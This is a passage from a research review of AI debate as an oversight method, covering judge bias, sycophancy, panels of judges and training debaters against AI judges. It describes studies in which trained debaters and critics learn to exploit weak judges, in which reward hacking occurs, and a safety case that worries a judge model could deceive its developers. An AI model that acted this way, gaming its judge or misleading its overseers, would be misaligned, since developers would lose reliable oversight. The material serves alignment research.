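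The behaviour resembles sycophancy, which Rahman and colleagues describe as adapting to a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. A tendency to agree with whoever is speaking has a strong effect when only one side speaks, as in a consultancy. In a debate, the two sides pull the judge in opposite directions, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4, with a true stance, gave up a right answer in only 4% of debates, compared with 20.5% of consultancies.

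GPT-4o behaved similarly as a judge in Rahman and colleagues' study. It was more accurate when a consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Its accuracy varied less in debates.

A lone speaker doesn't always persuade AI judges, though. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement by the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made the average verdict harsher, even though it was meant to win an acquittal or a lesser charge.

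That is not necessarily backfire. A defendant who apologizes also admits that she did something, and a juror can reasonably treat an emotional plea with no new facts as a sign that there are none. People responded the same way in the stick game described in an earlier section. The jurors also never heard a prosecutor reply, so the experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate.

### The order of the arguments

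Much of Gemma's sharp drop in accuracy came from the order in which it read the arguments. Without an assigned stance, it was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 27.3% when it came second. It therefore chose the first answer about 70% of the time, and slightly more often when that answer was wrong. Its verdicts after reading a debate contained almost no information about which side was right.

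Llama-3.1-8B also chose the first answer about 70% of the time, but it did so more often when that answer was right (83%) than when it was wrong (58%). The order of the answers had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4's choices.

Prior belief can't explain these differences, and the small models' confidence didn't reflect them. Gemma's confidence stayed between 93 and 100 out of 100 in every condition with an assigned stance, even where its accuracy fell by half.

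Which position judges favour depends on the debate format. In these debates, the two sides wrote each round at the same time, without seeing each other's latest argument. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* instead found a bias towards the second speaker when the sides took turns. The second speaker can then answer the first, so part of its advantage may come from having the better argument.

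The same model can also behave differently in different experiments. Argument order strongly affected Qwen2.5-7B in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but Rahman and colleagues found the model less sensitive than GPT-4o to whether the correct side spoke first. A developer therefore can't test a judge for this bias once and assume the result will hold for a new format.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favoured the answer in one position, and did so more in debates than when they answered questions directly. Judging every question in both orders didn't change average accuracy, so they recommend randomising the order. This is enough to compare methods fairly, because right and wrong answers benefit equally, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. To make individual verdicts more reliable, a developer could show the judge both orders and discard verdicts that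 change, though this doubles the number of judgements.

### When debate helped AI judges

In an earlier study, Kenton and colleagues tested four judges on nine sets of 128 questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. They compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout, but debate's advantage over answering alone depended on whether the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't.

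When only the debaters could read the source text, debate improved the accuracy of every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. A debate passes on only some of the information in the text, though, and judges did better still when they read it themselves.

When there was no hidden text, debate made Gemma 7B less accurate, helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, although there the judge and the debaters were the same model. These results suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments.

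Carro and colleagues tentatively explain their own results in the same way. The small models may have been too weak to evaluate arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Opus 4.5 in ability. But this explanation fits the results only loosely. GPT-5.2 was the model that improved, even though it is newer and by most measures stronger than Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o, which is weaker than both, did not improve.

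A difference in knowledge fits both studies better. Debate helped judges who couldn't know the answer without the hidden text but did little for judges who mostly knew it already. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

AI judges may also lack practice. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepares models to answer questions directly, and that judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. Some of their results fit this explanation. AI judges did no better with three rounds of debate than with one, whereas people did better in longer debates. Asking AI judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead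 of the debaters' better reasoning. If lack of practice is the problem, training models on debates with known answers might make them better judges.

### Judges with a persona

Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and asked it to judge the same claims. After debates, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Telling the debaters about the persona made little difference, since accuracy was 77.3% when they didn't know it.

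This seems to conflict with the failures of judges with a false stance, but the two experiments gave their judges different instructions. The persona prompt that Rahman and colleagues give for consultancies tells the judge to determine the truth and doesn't forbid it to use its general knowledge. Their debaters could also cite sources that the judge hadn't seen, so the debates probably gave the judge new information.

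Judges' beliefs were also less closely tied to the answers for the COVID-19 claims, many of which fit either outlook. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a judge with a false stance usually had to go against it to be right.

The personas may even have contained hints about the claims. The consultancy prompt lists 13 beliefs, including whether hydroxychloroquine works as a treatment, and one of the claims was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital. The researchers had also matched claims to the questions each participant had answered in the survey. A persona's belief would have helped it judge some claims if the belief was right and hindered it if the belief was wrong. Researchers could see which effect was larger by comparing results on claims where the persona's beliefs were right with results on claims where they were wrong.

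The persona judges also didn't reproduce the judgments of the people they imitated, agreeing with them on 66.1% of debates. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree on about 61% of debates even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges slightly more often, on 67.9% of debates. These personas are therefore a poor substitute for people in research on how human judges make mistakes.

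### The debaters' own beliefs

A judge may also respond to signs of what the debaters believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports the effect in its title. Kenton and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. They note that developers had trained the models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

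A judge can look better than it is if it can tell which side the stronger model believes. On questions without a hidden text, the stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the right answer 84% of the time when it answered directly. A judge who always picked the side that model believed would therefore also be right 84% of the time, without weighing the arguments. But it would repeat the stronger model's mistakes, which debate is supposed to catch.

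Kenton and colleagues separated the debates by whether the model's own answer was right. Judges noticed a wrong answer much more often when an opponent argued against it than when the model argued alone, but with an opponent they were somewhat less accurate when the model's answer was right. The opponent therefore made judges more sceptical in general, and more so when the model's answer was wrong.

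The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues speculate that models prefer text from their own family. Such a preference can't favour either side when the same model writes both, but it could distort the results if a developer set one company's model against another's.

### Personas, language and culture

If a persona can change an AI judge's verdicts, a model might also handle contradictions differently when it plays people from different cultures or reads debates in different languages, but these persona experiments provide little evidence about that. Wu found that a juror's political ideology strongly affected how severe its verdicts were, and that jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants with a similar background. Both findings concern which side a judge favours, and a judge can favour one side without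 being more inclined to compromise or polarise.

Carro and colleagues added demographic details, such as "an Asian person" or "a lifelong Republican", to some of the small models' stances. Final accuracy was 1 to 5 points lower than with the stance alone. Each persona combined five details at random, so the results can't show the effect of any one detail. The participants Rahman and colleagues imitated all lived in the United States.

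Cultural personas would also raise the problem of obedience again. A model trained on text about the Chinese "middle way" could imitate it when told to play a Chinese judge, even though the experiments described earlier cast doubt on whether Chinese people reason that way. Changing only the language would avoid telling the model how to behave. Researchers could translate debates into Chinese and English, give the judge no stance or persona, and compare its credences before and after each debate. They would also have to check its accuracy in each language without a debate, because a model with weaker factual recall in one language may appear more willing to compromise when it is only less sure of the answer.

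## Combining several judges

A judge may misread an argument that everyone else understands, or she may share a false belief with most other people. If several judges read the same debate, the others can outvote the one who misread it, but voting can't correct a false belief they all hold. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists open questions about combining judges, including whether to weight them by confidence and whether to let them talk before they decide.

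### What a majority can correct

The usual argument for panels is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If judges are each right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and adding judges brings its accuracy closer to 100%. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time. All three are right in 21.6% of debates and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. A panel of nine such judges is right in 73%.

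By the same arithmetic, when judges are usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. This matters because debate can improve judges' accuracy and still leave it below 50%. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people with false general beliefs were right 44% of the time after a debate, and a majority of three independent judges at that level would be right only 42% of the time.

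Judges are independent if one judge's mistake on a question doesn't make another judge's mistake on it more likely. A shared belief breaks this condition. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on two thirds of questions, but a shared false belief lowers this to 20% on the rest. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall, a panel of three 63%, and a panel of nine 66%. No panel, however large, can do better than 67%. The largest panels would split about 80 to 20 on every question and be wrong on a third of them, so the size of the majority wouldn't show which answers to distrust.

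Judges can also make the same mistakes because they read the same debate. In nearly half of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. Adding more judges to read the same transcript wouldn't have revealed that evidence, but a second debate on the question might have.

### How independent AI judges are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence AI panels have. Nine models from seven model families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The calculation converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

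effective number of judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main set of questions *r* was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise that number above 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time on these questions, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the same models made their mistakes independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

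On each of the three sets of questions, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. Matching the best model is a hard standard, because a developer can't identify that model without knowing the answers, and the best model on one set wasn't the best on another. Kohli also included many questions on which people disagree. The models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people rejected, which would make their errors look more correlated. But the result was similar when the models chose the better of two responses, so ambiguous questions are probably not the whole explanation. None of these tasks involved a debate.

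### Counting verdicts or averaging credences

The two judges who followed Bayes' rule in the earlier example finished with credences of 92% and 43% in the true answer. They would tie in a vote, but averaging their credences gives about 68% and the right verdict. With a third judge at 43%, the majority would choose the wrong answer, but the average would still be 59% for the right one, because averaging, unlike voting, takes into account that the judges on the wrong side were nearly undecided.

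Averaging can also pick the wrong answer when a majority vote would pick the right one. If two judges give the true answer a 65% probability and a third gives it 3%, the average is 44%. Averaging therefore works best when more confident judges are more often correct.

Of the other pairs in that example, the pair who under-reacted average about 58% and the pair who compromised average 55%, so both still reach the right verdict. The polarised pair, at 88% and 12%, average exactly 50%. Their opposite errors cancel, but the average also loses all the information the debate could have given them.

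In confidence-weighted voting, each judge casts a vote and confident votes count for more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, instead trained a system to predict how reliable each AI judge would be on a particular text, then combined the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable. The combined scores matched human ratings better than those of single judges or fixed panels. However, the system has to learn from texts that people have already scored, so it is of little use for tasks that people can't score reliably. Weighting also can't correct a mistake that every judge makes. Even with access to the correct answers, the methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

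### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues formed their human voting panels after the experiment by grouping people who had read the same debate and answered separately. This gave them 72 panels of three.

| Panels' accuracy | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Confidence-weighted, most members with a true general belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
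| Confidence-weighted, most members with a false general belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |

The rise was statistically significant for both voting methods, and the weighted vote had the highest final accuracy of any method tried with people. But weighting added only two correct verdicts out of 72. People who judged alone were right 57.6% of the time, and with so few panels, the panels' lead over them could also be chance.

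The 19-point rise in the majority vote's accuracy overstates how much people learned from the debates, since the individual members improved by only 13 points. A majority vote amplifies its members' leaning. Members leaned slightly towards the wrong answer before the debate and towards the right one after it, so voting lowered accuracy at the start and raised it at the end.

Panels in which most members had a false belief were right 44.4% of the time, no better than a single judge with a false belief.

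Some participants, including members of these panels, discussed the debate before giving a final answer. They talked in an online chat room for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, as seven people gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one. Even so, average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In a separate condition, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

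### Panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues gave each judge on the AI panels a true or a false stance, and one stance always had a majority of one. The true stance had the majority in half the panels. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the mixed panels drew on five models from three companies.

| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
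| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Seven copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| Three copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three copies, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three mixed models, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The rows for voting and forced consensus show how often the panel as a whole was right, and the other rows show how often its individual members were right. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy, with or without confidence weights, and panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three.

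The design made this outcome likely. Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered in line with its stance, and in half the panels the majority held the false stance, so a vote was bound to be right about half the time. The experiment shows that a majority vote can't correct a false belief that most of the panel shares. It provides less evidence about panels whose members make unrelated mistakes, because the researchers didn't test voting with mixed models.

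Confidence was also a weak indicator of correctness. After a debate, these judges were about 10 points more confident when their answer matched their stance, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Weighting by confidence therefore mostly favored answers that matched the judge's stance.

Forcing panels to agree significantly lowered their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. But the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for most of the five-point fall. In training, a developer could discard those panels' debates instead of rewarding the wrong debater.

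Discussion produced a significant gain only in mixed-model panels of seven judges, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Half of that gain made up for accuracy the judges had lost during the debate. These panels also used demographic personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could have made discussion useful.

### Giving way to the majority

Debate moved the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with true and false stances further apart, and discussion then brought them closer together than before the debate. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, judges with a true stance were 91% accurate before the debate, 97% after it and 85% after discussion. For judges with a false stance, accuracy was 11%, then 4%, then 15%.

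Judges who held the minority view after the debate sometimes deferred to the majority rather than settling in the middle, even though these averages moved towards 50% in both groups. They switched answers in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges and 5% of majority judges switched. The minority judges who switched without being forced to agree went from about 78% confident in their old answer to roughly 74% confident in the new one, so their credence in the old answer fell to about 26%.

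It can be reasonable for a judge to defer to colleagues who disagree with her. Suppose she is 80% sure of her answer, and two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time both disagree. If they reached their views independently, their disagreement is 5.4-to-1 evidence against her, so her credence should fall to 42% and she should switch. If they always make the same mistakes as each other, the second colleague's view adds no evidence, so her credence should fall only to 63% and she should keep her answer. Copies of one model with the same stance are much closer to always sharing mistakes than to being independent.

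Minority judges in these panels sometimes changed their answers, whether or not they were right. In panels of three copies, 26% of minority judges who were right abandoned their answer, while 18% of those who were wrong adopted the correct one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that wrong answers are more persuasive, but there was no sign that discussion favoured the truth.

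Mixed panels of seven favoured the right answer. In these panels, 28% of minority judges with a false stance switched to the right answer, while only 11% of those with a true stance abandoned it. One possible reason is that the panels included models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been more likely than Claude Sonnet 4 to drop a false stance when judging alone.

The experiment also can't show whether a minority judge switches because it is outnumbered or because it reads more arguments for the other side, since two judges write more than one. Researchers could test this by showing the minority judge only the others' verdicts, or equal amounts of argument for each side, and seeing when it switches.

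### Why discussion may help more with quantities

Discussion has worked much better in some experiments on numerical estimates. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), 5,180 people at a live event answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They first answered alone, then had a minute to agree on an answer in groups of five, and finally answered alone again. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time without discussion reduced the error by less than 3%.

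The groups' answers were more accurate than the average of their members' first estimates, and more accurate than six other simple rules for combining those estimates would have produced, so the groups were doing more than compromising. In a laboratory version with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed much more to their answers than averaging had.

Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. The combined answers of five people from five different groups were more accurate than those of five people from the same group. A developer with 15 debate judges might therefore get better judgments by dividing them into several discussion groups than by putting them all in one.

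Shared political beliefs needn't prevent this kind of learning. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, found that people who exchanged estimates only with members of their own party became more accurate and less polarised. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* adds the important caveat that the participants were motivated to be accurate.

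Verdicts behave differently because nobody can move part of the way from yes to no. People who learn that most others agree with them rarely change their answer, so most of the switching is towards the majority. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, tested this in 60 trials, each with 20 people who saw one another's answers to a question with two possible answers. Groups that started with a correct majority gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy, while those that started with a wrong majority lost 6.3. In one trial, a 53% majority for the wrong answer grew to 74%. People who were wrong were still more likely to change their answer (21%) than people who were right (13%).

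Sharing numbers before a vote doesn't always solve the problem, and can make the vote worse even when it improves the estimates. Becker and colleagues give the example of a team that can buy software for $100,000 or build it for less. The members' estimates of the building cost average $132,500 at first, and 60% of them vote to buy. During discussion the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the truth. But some members with low estimates move up towards the average, past $100,000, so 80% now vote to buy, the more expensive option.

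A debate judge's credence is also a number, so a panel can exchange credences even when the question has only two answers. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021) had people judge together whether news was true, exchanging either probabilities or true-or-false verdicts. Exchanging probabilities made their judgments substantially more accurate and eliminated polarisation between them, while people who exchanged only verdicts learned less from one another. This suggests that a debate panel should share credences and then average them instead of voting.

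Even then, discussion may not be useful after a debate. The people at the live event brought different knowledge to their groups, and one of them might have known the height of a similar building. Judges who have all read the same debate have less to tell each other, which could explain why the human discussions in Carro and colleagues' study added nothing. Researchers could test this by giving each member of a panel a different debate on the same question.

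## How judges' responses affect the reliability of debate

A panel of judges can outvote one member's mistake, but not a mistake that most members share. Similarly, over thousands of verdicts in training, random errors mostly cancel out because they favour each side about equally, but systematic errors add up because they push verdicts in the same direction on the same kind of question. A judge who compromises between the debaters usually weakens the reward for honesty, but one who holds a false belief can reward the wrong debater.

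### What a compromising judge costs

A developer could reward each debater with the judge's final credence in its answer. If the judge is 80% confident in one answer, the debater defending it gets 0.80 and the other gets 0.20. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a reward of this kind in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and their debaters did slightly better with it than with logarithmic versions.

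Suppose several judges read debates that favour the true answer by 4 to 1, that each credence also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that a developer wants the average credence to be two standard errors from 50%. The table shows how far ahead the honest debater finishes and how many judgments the developer needs to detect that lead.

| Judge | Credence in the true answer | Honest debater's lead | Judgments needed |
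|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50% and follows Bayes' rule | 80% | 60 points | 4 |
| Starts at 50% and compromises | 65% | 30 points | 16 |
| Starts at 10% and follows Bayes' rule | 31% | −38 points | 10, in favour of the wrong debater |

The compromising judge still favours the truth but halves the honest debater's lead. This quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgments.

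The factor of four holds only if the random variation stays the same size. If the judge moves every credence she would have reported halfway to 50%, she halves the variation too. The developer could then recover the original credences by doubling each one's distance from 50%. Compromise reduces reliability when the variation has a separate cause, such as a slip in entering the number.

Compromise also makes judges less reliable for a developer who uses only their verdicts. It can't change a verdict by itself, but it moves the judge's credence closer to 50%, where a small random error is enough to change the verdict. With the variation assumed above, a judge gives the wrong verdict 16% of the time if their credence averages 80%, and 31% of the time if it averages 65%.

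False balance does more harm than shifting all judgments evenly towards the middle. Training improves arguments by comparing the rewards they earn, so if a judge gives strong and weak arguments nearly the same credence, training does little to favour the strong ones.

### What a false belief costs

The judge in the table's last row follows Bayes' rule and still rewards the wrong debater. Suppose she is the road official and starts with a credence of 10% that any old bridge can safely carry a heavy load. If she judges a thousand debates about old bridges that are safe, the developer will learn precisely that her average credence after a debate is 31%. More data doesn't bring the reward closer to the truth. Discarding uncertain verdicts doesn't either, because a firm false belief can make a judge confident.

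If a judge is right only 60% of the time but makes her mistakes at random, the majority of 100 of her verdicts will favour the honest side about 97% of the time. She could be more useful in training than a judge who is right 90% of the time but always wrong about old bridges, at least if questions about old bridges are important.

The harm from the false belief depends on who chooses the sides. If the AI system chooses its own answer, as in the original design, it gets a higher reward for answering that old bridges are unsafe, and it will learn to give that answer. If the developer assigns the sides, the honest debater starts at a disadvantage whatever it argues, so the disadvantage alone doesn't favour one argument over another. A better argument can still raise the reward from 20% to 31% if the reward is the judge's credence, but if the reward is the verdict, both arguments lose and the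 debater can't learn which was better.

One possible remedy is to reward debaters for how far they move the judge. The official's credence in the true answer rose from 10% to 31%, so the honest debater would be rewarded. This could work with any judge who moves in the right direction, even if she under-reacts. It fails with a judge who polarises, because her credence in the true answer falls. An evenly split panel may not help either, since the errors of judges who polarise can cancel out and give neither debater an advantage.

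### Why debaters come to suit their judge

The judge's decisions are the only information about the truth that training uses. If two arguments are equally sound and one fits the judge's beliefs better, that one gets more reward and becomes more common. The same happens if the argument that fits her beliefs is unsound. Debaters can therefore learn to exploit a weak judge without being told what her weaknesses are.

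Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when developers optimise AI research for human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose a system's first 1,000 answers include 90 errors that judges catch nine times in ten and 10 errors that they catch one time in ten. If training eliminates every error the judges catch, 9 of each kind remain. The judges would catch only half of these 18 errors, compared with 82% of the original 100. A judge's error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to her error rate afterwards.

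### The first evidence from trained debaters

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win and then checked whether the judge became more accurate. The debaters, versions of the small model Llama 3 8B, each gave two speeches and could read a story that the judge couldn't. The researchers had first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human judgments of earlier debates and consultancies. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

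The debaters practised against copies of themselves without being told which answers were correct. During training, their win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, winning 50% of the time instead of 36%, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

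Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether their models had learned to persuade judges in general or only the judge used in training. They asked GPT-4o, which they had not trained, to judge the same models. The models' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had apparently learned more about how to persuade one particular judge. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants quoted fewer.

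The experiment provides less support for the idea that debate works because honest debaters refute lies. Across all the versions tested, the judge was right 68% of the time after a single consultancy, and 72% of the time when the researchers averaged its credences from two separate consultancies, one for each answer. It was right 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers from consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 77% of the time after debates. Most of the improvement from 68% to 77% therefore came from reading both cases rather than from the debaters' replies to each other.

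That is encouraging for a judge who finds refutations difficult, but it doesn't show what happens when a lie sounds as convincing as the truth until someone refutes it. The judge also couldn't see the story, and later experiments found smaller benefits when no information was hidden.

### When a critic improves the reward

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines rewards in a setting where the judge can see the whole task. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. A stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of that model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution without a critic.

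The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table shows how much the critic improved this score and, from a review of the judges' correct verdicts, how often they worked through the problem themselves instead of relying on what the other models had told them.

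| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
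| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the other two. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but remained significant.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less than it did without a critic. The judges in these pairs seem to have treated the disagreement as two pieces of testimony to summarise. This resembles false balance, although the study didn't measure whether their credences moved towards 50%.

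The experiment had only five pairs, and both conditions failed together, so it can't show which condition matters more. It does suggest that, before training, a developer could usefully compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's and test whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

In the three successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions after debate than after consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. This helps training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a system to repeat its mistake, which does more harm than withholding a reward for a right one. The critic did not make every judge more negative. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions when it saw them without arguments, and debate corrected many of those verdicts.

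In the successful pairs, further rounds of argument rarely changed the outcome, and judges gave the same verdict after the critic's opening statement as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computing power alone didn't explain the benefit. But the study only measured the accuracy of rewards and didn't train a model on them. A model trained on those rewards may learn to produce the mistakes that its judge misses.

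### Training against a weaker judge

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested that possibility in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model replaces the human judge. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout.

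In the standard version, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Eight votes average out some of the judge's random errors, but can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

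The researchers knew the right answers but used them in training only in a third version, which rewarded the model directly for being correct. They could therefore measure how well the judge's verdicts matched those answers as training went on.

Under the standard method, the model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy improved at first and then fell. The judge's verdicts also grew less accurate. The judge hadn't changed, so the solutions it was reading must have changed. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up after its peak.

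Debate peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the standard method and 77.3% for training on the right answers, so it recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its performance declined faster, as expected. Adding a rebuttal by the solver slowed the decline, and the model became nearly as accurate as it did with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the stronger judge. The benefit with the weaker judge differs from the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rebuttals add almost nothing, but that study measured judgments of untrained debaters. Rebuttals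 may become useful only after training has made the critic harder to judge.

Telling debaters to be honest didn't make up for a weak judge. In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it only for turning the judge against the solver, so it learned to attack correct solutions too. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, training gradually overrode that instruction as well, and the solver became about as accurate as before.

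A judge's reluctance to change its verdict may also slow the critic's learning. In a further experiment, the researchers used known answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when they trained it to classify them directly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. If a judge under-reacts to good arguments, the critic receives little more reward for a good argument than for a poor one, so it has little to learn from.

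The success of debate also depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. The researchers added this limit because the critic won almost every time in early runs without one. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error, which is a serious problem for a method meant to expose such errors.

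According to the DeepMind paper, Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result. Debate training made answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge. The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference partly to Wells and colleagues using easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers write that it is often easier to convince an AI judge than to solve the task. If so, a model that has little left to learn about the task can increase its reward mainly by becoming more convincing.

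Both experiments used mathematics, where a judge can often check an objection line by line. Neither shows whether debate would keep a judge reliable on questions that people have strong beliefs about and that no calculation can settle.

### What the safety case assumes about judges

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a system that does AI research inside a company. The developer would have to show that training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies, that those strategies are honest, that the system stays honest in use, and that the few remaining errors can't cause a disaster. The quality of judging is part of the second claim.

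Buhl and colleagues measure a debate against a process that nobody could run in practice, in which judges answer the small question at the end of every path through the tree of possible arguments. If the judges would answer those questions wrongly, a perfect debate would reproduce the wrong result.

Random errors should cancel out over training, so Buhl and colleagues require a limit only on systematic error. There are two places where it can arise:

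- Human judges may differ systematically from the truth, for example because a claim appeals to a common bias.
- The AI model that imitates human judges in most debates may differ systematically from those people, possibly on purpose.

Practice debates could provide evidence about how well humans judge. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may still judge other subjects badly. In those subjects, researchers could check for known biases but would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also say that nobody knows what level of systematic error would be low enough. For the model that imitates human judges, they suggest testing whether it is capable of deceiving its developers, although this test may not reassure anyone once judge models are highly capable.

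They make the task easier by limiting the system to technical research and excluding questions about values, where they expect more bias. They still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. Even in technical research, people could make a mistake like the bridge official's about old bridges, for example if most researchers wrongly believed that a certain kind of experiment was reliable.

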